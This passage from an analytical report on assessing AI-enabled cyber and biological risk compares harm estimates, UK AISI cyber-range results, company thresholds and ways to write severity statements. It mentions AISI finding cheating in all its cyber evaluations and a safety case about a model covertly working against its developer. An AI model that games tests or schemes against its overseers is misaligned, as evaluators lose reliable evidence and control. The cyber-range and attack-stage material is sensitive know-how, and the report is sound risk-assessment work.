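| Vetted customers only | 0.001 | 0.090 | $0.32 billion |
| Internal use only | About 0 | About 0 | Less than $0.01 billion |

To keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access (1 ÷ 67.9). That target rises to about 7% if cybercrime costs $100 billion a year and falls to 0.7% if it costs $1 trillion. Anterola and colleagues take the $1 billion figure from California's single-incident rule as a rough reference.

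The multipliers are guesses too, and some look odd. For example, they imply that safety filters stop more of the harm from the most capable attackers than from amateurs. That makes sense if the filters concentrate on advanced requests, but skilled attackers should also be better at getting around them. To replace the guesses, auditors would need to measure how often false identities pass the vetting, how often users defeat the filters and how easily somebody could steal the model.

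The row for vetted customers shows why the counting method matters for safeguards. Vetting removes 99.9% of the exposure to amateurs but only 91% of the exposure to states, which can pose as legitimate customers. A developer could easily meet the 1.5% target and still leave the most capable attackers with far more access than that.

Restricted access may not help for long either. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found in 2026 that the leading downloadable models performed about as well on cyber tasks as restricted models released four to seven months earlier. Once a downloadable model catches up, attackers can get similar capabilities without being vetted, so the multiplier for vetted customers no longer applies to them.

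### SaferAI's nine scenarios

The research organisation SaferAI published an earlier and more detailed set of estimates in December 2025, in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Its nine scenarios are phishing, data breaches, the sale of stolen access to other criminals, attacks that overload websites, ransomware against small and large firms, sabotage of small and large infrastructure facilities, and state espionage. The paper models small and large targets separately for ransomware and sabotage to test whether AI lets attackers move up to bigger victims.

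SaferAI approached 43 human specialists, and the nine who took part assessed only one scenario, ransomware against small firms. They estimated how an AI model that could solve test tasks up to a given difficulty would affect each of ten factors, such as the number of attackers. Each specialist made 50 estimates, covering five levels of difficulty, and gave ranges and reasons. They then discussed and revised their answers. For the other eight scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the estimates in the role of five imaginary experts, and one human specialist checked them for implausible values.

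In the ransomware scenario, which used both methods, the language model's probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower. The humans' figure for the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times the model's. This gap matters most for the infrastructure scenarios, which have no human estimates of uplift. If the model's estimates were too low there as well, those results understate the risk, although the nine specialists could have been too pessimistic.

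In SaferAI's estimates, phishing showed the largest increase from the AI systems of the time, and it is also the largest single item in Anterola and colleagues' total. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because SaferAI inferred AI's effect from two sets of software security tasks, neither of which tests whether a model can deceive people.

For espionage and for ransomware against large firms, the estimated risk fell when attackers used AI. The language model's explanation was that the AI tools of the time might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. Part of the fall is probably an artefact of the model's ranges, which were narrower than the baseline's and so lowered the averages.

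There was no clear sign that AI would lead ransomware gangs to target larger firms. In the scenario where AI could solve every test task, more attackers targeted large infrastructure facilities, but successful attacks increased more at small ones.

SaferAI assumes that attackers have full use of the AI system, so its results don't measure the effect of vetting or filters. It gives ranges, whereas Anterola and colleagues give single figures. But these ranges describe uncertainty about the average yearly loss, so an assessor can't use them to find the chance of a $1 billion attack.

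### Estimates of a single disaster

Some newer work starts with a single disaster. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (July 2026) considers malware that spreads by itself and destroys data. It finds that the main obstacle for attackers is developing a rare kind of software exploit. If AI let a quarter of moderately skilled attackers develop such exploits, the added damage would plausibly be billions of dollars a year.

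The researchers also asked specialists and forecasters for the probability that at least one worm would cause $10 billion or more in damage. This question is more useful for estimating the harm from a single incident, because an average of billions of dollars a year doesn't show how large any one attack would be.

GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page summarises a July 2026 report by Matthew van der Merwe on the US power grid. In his catastrophic case, about 100 million people lose power for roughly a week. That is about 700 million person-days without power, around four orders of magnitude more disruption than the worst recorded cyberattack on a grid. Because the gap is so large, we can learn from past attacks how a grid attack begins, but little about whether one could grow to that size.

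### What to test for each

| | Many small losses | One disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | Does AI make ordinary attacks cheaper or more convincing? | Can AI do what only a few expert teams can do now? |
| Tasks | Personalised messages, long conversations with victims, routine intrusions | Finding flaws in widely used software, long intrusions, reaching control systems, prolonging an outage |
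| Result to record | Average success rate and cost per attempt | Best result with a large budget |
| Safeguards must | Stop most misuse by ordinary users | Stop nearly every attempt by a few determined users |

Whether a model's average or best result matters more depends on the attack. A fraudster who sends a million messages cares about the average. A group that wants to black out a region can try for months and needs to succeed only once, so a model that fails nine times in ten may still be good enough.

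Public testing has concentrated on technical attacks. AISI has also developed a method for measuring how text-based AI models could help with three complex fraud and cybercrime scenarios. This method is closer to what is needed to assess aggregate harm.

### Results from the cyber ranges

A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which people or AI systems can practise attacks. AISI's main range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from exploring a corporate network to taking it over completely. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. A second range, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

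The April figures for GPT-5.5 come from Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The May figures come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

| AI model | Date of results | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | Not completed |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 2 of 10 | Not completed |
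| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | No completion reported |

The two counts for Mythos Preview come from different versions of the model. AISI received a newer version after its first report, and that version was the first to complete both ranges. AISI doesn't explain why GPT-5.5 went from two completions to three, but a difference of one completion in ten attempts could easily be chance.

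Anterola and colleagues use the April count for GPT-5.5 and the May count for Mythos Preview, which makes the gap between the two models look wider than it was in either month. They also list Mythos Preview's six completions beside an average of 22 steps, which AISI reported for the earlier version. If they had used that version's three completions, their estimate of added harm would have been about $59 billion instead of $67.9 billion.

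Small improvements in reliability at each step greatly increase the chance of completing a long attack. If each of the 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model that succeeded at each step 96.3% of the time would complete the range in 30% of attempts. At 98.4% per step, it would do so in 60%. At that same rate, an attack with 100 such steps would succeed about 20% of the time. Real steps aren't equally hard, but the calculation helps explain how a model can go from no completions to several within months.

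Anterola and colleagues propose that developers add safeguards once a model's completion rate on The Last Ones is distinguishable from zero, meaning that the lower end of a confidence interval is above zero. The test would allow 100 million tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) per attempt. The confidence interval is meant to prevent developers from reacting to one lucky run, but with the interval they chose, a single completion is always enough. The rule could also miss a capable model, because a model with a true completion rate of 10% would fail all ten attempts about 35% of the time. More attempts and a minimum of two or three completions would make the rule more reliable.

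### What a completed range shows

A completed run of The Last Ones shows that an AI model can take over a small, weakly defended corporate network without human help, once someone has given it a way in. AISI stresses that its ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so it can't tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

*AgentCyberRange* (2026) covers part of what AISI's ranges leave out, because its simulated attacks begin outside the network. The systems it tested could find weaknesses, exploit them and extend a break-in, but were "not yet reliable end-to-end attackers". OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since, so neither set of results is a safe upper limit on what AI can do now.

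Cooling Tower is more relevant to infrastructure, since a completed run reaches the control system. The early failures revealed little about that stage because the first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary computer network, as did GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The newer version's three completions are therefore the first evidence from this range that an AI model can get through both the network and the control system, though they involved only one small simulated site.

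An assessor can use the results to raise her estimate for taking over one network, and perhaps for reaching control systems. Neither AISI range measures how many targets an attacker could hit at once or how long the outage would last, so she has to estimate those from other evidence.

Evaluators need to check completed tasks for cheating before counting them, because a model that takes a shortcut through a test may not have shown any ability to attack a real network. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

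### The companies' cyber thresholds

Many company frameworks describe abilities or outcomes that could shift the advantage from defenders to attackers, according to the Frontier Model Forum. The wording below comes from Anterola and colleagues' comparison.

| Company and level | What the AI model must do |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Remove bottlenecks to larger cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws |
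| OpenAI, Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Help enough with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Anthropic | No cyber threshold as of July 2026 |

The definition of High concerns scale, so it fits a worry about many attacks as well as large ones. Critical is closer to the single disaster, because few groups today can break into many well-defended critical systems. Neither definition mentions an amount of harm. OpenAI's general definition of severe harm starts at hundreds of billions of dollars but doesn't say whether the damage must come from one event. The $135.8 billion estimated for a downloadable model would pass a $100 billion threshold only if many small losses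 can be added together, because no single event in that calculation comes near that amount.

Google DeepMind's threshold depends on harm as well as ability. "Expected harm" suggests a sum over many possible attacks, while "high impact" and "severe scale" suggest large attacks. A model that automated attacks causing mostly small losses, for instance, could meet OpenAI's High threshold without meeting Google DeepMind's.

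Anthropic left its cyber threshold undecided in version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped the category in version 3.0, although it still tests for cyber abilities. In April 2026, OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High, added safeguards and set up a programme for trusted users. Anthropic's Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones, but no threshold in Anthropic's policy applied to it. A company can restrict a model without a threshold, but outsiders then have no stated limit to hold it to.

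Anterola and colleagues think Mythos Preview met OpenAI's definition of High. The better evidence for this is the model's ability to find and exploit flaws by itself, which AISI also reported. The cyber range result alone doesn't prove it, because the range's network is undefended and the definition refers to reasonably hardened targets.

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at the Critical cyber level. It began releasing the model two days later. Axios reported that OpenAI limited the full cyber abilities to a small group of testers. Two months earlier, Anterola and colleagues had concluded that companies couldn't yet agree on a common rule at the Critical level, because neither Google DeepMind nor Anthropic had an equivalent level.

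Astra's classification also makes their estimate of added harm out of date. They assumed that a model like Mythos Preview would give the most capable attackers almost no useful help. That assumption is hard to defend for a model its own developer rates Critical, so anyone applying the calculation to Astra should first replace the success rates for levels 4 and 5.

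## Writing the severity statement and checking it

OpenAI's Critical level describes what a model can do to well-defended systems, but not how much harm must follow. An assessor can close gaps like this with a severity statement, a short paragraph at the start of a threat model that records every choice about harm in one place. It needs six items:

- the unit, with a rule for doubtful cases such as delayed deaths
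- the severity threshold, as a number in that unit
- whether the number applies to a single incident or to a period, and when several events count as one incident
- the causal contribution that the AI system must make, measured against a fixed baseline
- the reference outcome, meaning the outcome the assessor reports, such as an average or the chance of passing the threshold
- the stages of the pathway that matter, given the other five choices.

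The baseline for measuring a model's causal contribution should have a date, such as the tools available in 2023, because a moving baseline allows "risk creep". Developers use many different baselines, including human performance, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes Meta's condition that a model must "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. If two equally capable models were released in the same week, this condition would cover neither, because each would enable the same scenarios. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI announces the change, stays more protective than the competitor and doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk.

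### Two invented statements

A biological statement might read:

> This assessment covers attacks with non-transmissible biological agents by small groups with basic scientific training. An attack is in scope if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, in all countries combined, in a single incident and within one year. The model contributes if access to it without safeguards raises a group's chance of causing more than 50 casualties by at least one percentage point per attempt, compared with the tools available in 2023. The assessor reports that chance and uses a reasonable worst case of 500 casualties to choose which stages to assess: acquisition, formulation (including production at scale) and delivery.

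A cyber statement might read:

> This assessment covers cyberattacks by organised criminals and states that cause more than 5 million person-days without electricity, water or emergency medical care in a single incident. Outages that one group causes within 30 days count as one incident. The model contributes if access to it without safeguards raises the yearly probability of such an incident by at least 0.1 percentage points, compared with 2023 tools. The assessor reports that probability and uses a reasonable worst case, in which 10 million people have no water for six days, to choose the stages. These are reaching enough operators or a supplier they share, reaching the systems that deliver the service, and keeping the service down.

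| | Biological statement | Cyber statement |
|---|---|---|
| Must be tested | Novices with and without the model, on harmless substitutes for acquisition, formulation and delivery | Finding flaws in shared software; working in many networks at once; reaching simulated control systems; prolonging an outage while people repair it |
| May be left out | Enhancement; trials with leading specialists; more tests of ideation | Fraud; data theft; ransomware against small firms; more tests of breaking into one ordinary network |
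| Needs its own statement | Transmissible agents; chemical weapons | Many small losses; attacks that kill people without interrupting a service |

The assessor can skip further tests of ideation, or of breaking into one ordinary network, only if she assumes that the model makes that stage certain to succeed. Leading models already do well at both, so the assumption adds little error, and she can spend the money saved on testing stages where the model's uplift is unknown. If she skipped the tests and assumed no uplift, she would be treating missing evidence as evidence that the model doesn't help.

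### How a faulty statement shows itself

If an assessor changes the severity threshold tenfold and her tests stay the same, she probably chose the tests first and added the number afterward. OpenAI may have this problem. One of its documents defines severe harm as starting at 50 deaths and another at thousands, yet both set their levels by similar abilities. Using the same tests can be justified, since the steps that lead to 1,000 deaths from a transmissible agent might also lead to 10,000, but the assessor should be able to explain this.

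Another sign is that two assessors read the same test results and reach different verdicts. This is easy to check before the statement is in use. Suppose two people independently judge 20 sets of results, and each decides that the model crossed the threshold in half of them. They would agree on about 10 by chance. If they agree on 14, they have reached only 4 of the 10 possible agreements beyond chance. They should then compare reasons, because more testing may settle a disagreement about how well the model performed but not one about what "meaningful" means.

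*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Centre for the Governance of AI, 2024) calls for companies to describe their commitments fully enough for a third party to carry out the framework independently, much as scientists describe a method so that others can repeat the experiment. The rubric's own criteria may not meet that standard, because they rely on abstract ideas such as robustness, and the rubric warns that graders may give different scores.

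A company may also reword a threshold after a model reaches it. xAI's draft framework of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released that July, exceeded the cyber thresholds, and the final framework, published in August, no longer contained them. Google DeepMind's threshold for speeding up AI research originally gave an example figure, "e.g. 2x" the 2020–2024 rate. Its September 2025 revision replaced this with "substantially accelerating from historical rates", though nobody has shown that a model had reached the old figure. Anthropic revised CB-2, its upper threshold for biological and chemical weapons, after conceding that many models met the old text, read literally.

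A company may reword a threshold to correct a mistake or to weaken it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* points out that outsiders can't tell which unless the company publishes a log of changes with reasons. The log should also state whether each current model crosses the threshold under both the old and the new wording. If a model crosses the old threshold but not the new one, readers can see what the revision changed.

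Finally, the statement may lead the assessor to clear every model or none. Either result can be correct, as when all the early chatbots were too weak to help an attacker. She can check for this by applying the statement to an old, weak model and to the strongest one available, both without safeguards. If the verdict is the same, she should describe a test result that would have changed it, because a threshold that no imaginable result could cross is useless for making decisions.

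### What the scoring of company frameworks found

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at SaferAI, scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and governance. Each criterion received a score from 0% (absent) to 100%. One researcher scored the first three groups and another scored governance, then two others reviewed all the scores.

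Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. OpenAI was close behind Anthropic at 33%. Scores for setting a risk tolerance, meaning the most risk a company will accept, were lower still, from 3% to 22%. Three criteria make up most of that score:

| Company | Tolerance described, at least in words | Scenario with a probability | Amount of harm with a probability | Score for setting a tolerance |
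|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 75% | 10% | 0% | 22% |
| OpenAI | 50% | 10% | 0% | 16% |
| xAI | 50% | 0% | 0% | 13% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 0% | 0% | 4% |

OpenAI's definition of severe harm was too vague to serve as a risk tolerance, mainly because it didn't state what probability of such harm OpenAI would accept. None of the other eleven companies gave such a probability either. If OpenAI added an acceptable probability for every risk and received full marks on the two middle columns, its score would rise from 16% to about 67%.

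An assessor can use a severity threshold without a probability to choose which scenarios to examine. A company deciding whether to release a model also needs to consider probability, which is why both invented statements include a rise in it.

Meta's score of 75% on the first criterion seems generous. Meta did better than OpenAI and xAI because it describes an outcome to prevent for each type of risk, such as "widespread economic damage" from AI-assisted fraud. But that description specifies the kind of harm and not the amount, so two assessors could easily disagree about whether $200 million in damage counts as widespread.

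SaferAI's researchers scored companies' documents, not their practices, and they acknowledge that a company could score well with a threshold set far too high. Some of them also helped write the risk management framework they took the criteria from. The study is good evidence that companies rarely publish acceptable probabilities, but it can't show whether they use them internally. Several companies have since revised their frameworks. The Anthropic score, for instance, is for version 2.2 of its policy.

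### When reviewers had to write the definition

Outside reviewers examined a Google DeepMind safety case that argued a model couldn't cause severe harm by covertly working against its developer, but the case didn't define severe harm. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, outsiders can't review a safety claim until the property it claims is fully defined.

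The reviewers found a partial definition in another Google DeepMind paper, which described severe harms as "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity". It gave human extinction as a clear example and a self-driving car crash as a clear non-example, because harm that happens regularly doesn't count. It left society to decide which harms in between are severe. Read strictly, the rule about regular harm would exclude ransomware attacks, which happen all the time, however much they cost in total.

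The reviewers built their own definition of severe harm from two sources. New York's RAISE Act uses thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. A scale from the UK's National Protective Security Authority defines severe harm as billions of pounds, 101–1,000 deaths or thousands of casualties. The reviewers took the money figure from the Act and the figures for people from the British scale, so an attack that killed 70 people and injured few would meet the Act's threshold but not the review's. The review is also inconsistent about deaths, giving a range of 100–1,000 in the main text and more than 100 in the appendix. Read literally, the main text excludes an attack that killed 5,000 people, which the reviewers surely didn't intend.

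These faults are small, and others can correct them because the reviewers published the definition they had to improvise. A different team could reasonably have set the threshold at thousands of deaths and reached a different conclusion about the same safety case. Google DeepMind could have prevented this by adding one sentence that defined the severity of harm.

### The sensitivity check

An assessor can catch several of these faults before she tests any model. She tries a threshold ten times lower and then one ten times higher than the original, and records which scenarios, stages and tests are added or removed each time. Lowering the threshold can only add scenarios and raising it can only remove them, but either change can alter which stage deserves attention first.

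Suppose the cyber statement has three scenarios. Ambulance dispatch fails for four days in a region of 250,000 people (1 million person-days). One power company with 2 million customers is down for four days (8 million). An attack on a shared supplier leaves 10 million people without water for six days (60 million).

| | 500,000 person-days | 5 million, as written | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
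| Scenarios | Ambulance dispatch enters | Power company and shared supplier | Power company leaves |
| Stages | A pathway that ends in an ordinary computer network enters | Control systems at one operator, or many operators through a supplier | The pathway through a single operator leaves |
| Tests | Disrupting one emergency service's network enters | As listed for the statement | Long outages at a single site leave; many sites at once and shared software stay |

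The tests change in both directions, so the threshold is doing some work.

For the biological statement, the assessor estimates a small group's chance at each stage without AI. These figures are invented:

| Stage | More than 5 casualties | More than 50, as written | More than 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideation | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Acquisition | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| Formulation, including production | 50% | 10% | 1% |
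| Delivery | 50% | 20% | 5% |
| Overall | 2.5% | 0.2% | 0.0025% |

A threshold of 5 casualties includes an attack on a small gathering, and acquisition is then the stage with the most room for improvement. Perfect help with acquisition would multiply the overall chance of success by 5, compared with 2 for any other stage, so the assessor would run trials of acquisition first. At thresholds of 50 and 500, formulation has the most room for improvement. The threshold of 500 also excludes small attacks, so the assessor would need harmless tests of production on a much larger scale.

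The check also exposes a fault in the statement, which counts the model as contributing if it adds one percentage point and assumes that the model makes ideation certain. At a threshold of 5 casualties, that assumption alone raises the chance from 2.5% to 5%, so every model would count as contributing, whatever the tests showed. At 50, the assumption raises the chance from 0.2% to 0.4%, and help at the other three stages would have to triple that to reach the limit of 1.2%. At 500, even a model that also made formulation certain would raise the chance only to 0.5%, and the assessor would clear it. The one-point rule works only near the threshold for which the assessor wrote it, so anyone who changes the threshold has to change the required contribution too.

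### Whether numbers give false precision

A figure like 50 casualties can look more scientific than it is, because nobody can predict the toll of an attack that closely. Koessler and colleagues accept that limits on risk are harder to evaluate reliably than limits on capability. Some people also argue that rigid commitments distort risk assessment. This is plausible, because a company that must stop at a certain number has a reason to estimate just below it. Flexible wording suits a company still learning how to manage these risks, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* acknowledges, but it makes outside scrutiny harder.

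However, if a policy refers only to "severe" harm, somebody still has to decide whether a poisoning that kills 60 people is in scope. That person may decide under pressure, shortly before a release, and leave no record. Google DeepMind's position that society should define severe harm has some merit, and Koessler and colleagues similarly regard regulators as the most legitimate actors to set limits on risk. But when Google DeepMind left the definition open, six reviewers supplied one rather than society.

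The objection about false precision is valid for the probability that an attack passes the severity threshold, but not for the threshold itself. The threshold is a decision, like a speed limit, and a speed limit of 50 isn't falsely precise just because 49 is nearly as dangerous. The probability is an estimate, so the assessor should give it as a range and keep any scenario whose range includes a real chance of passing the threshold, even if her best guess is that the attack would fall below it.

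So the reply seems stronger for harms that people can count. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* sensibly sets its own threshold at 10,000 deaths or $100 billion and calls the figures somewhat arbitrary. A reader who thinks 10,000 is too high can propose another number, which is much harder to do when the threshold is just "catastrophic". For manipulation or loss of dignity, where any number would be invented, a detailed example of the least serious case in scope would set the threshold better.
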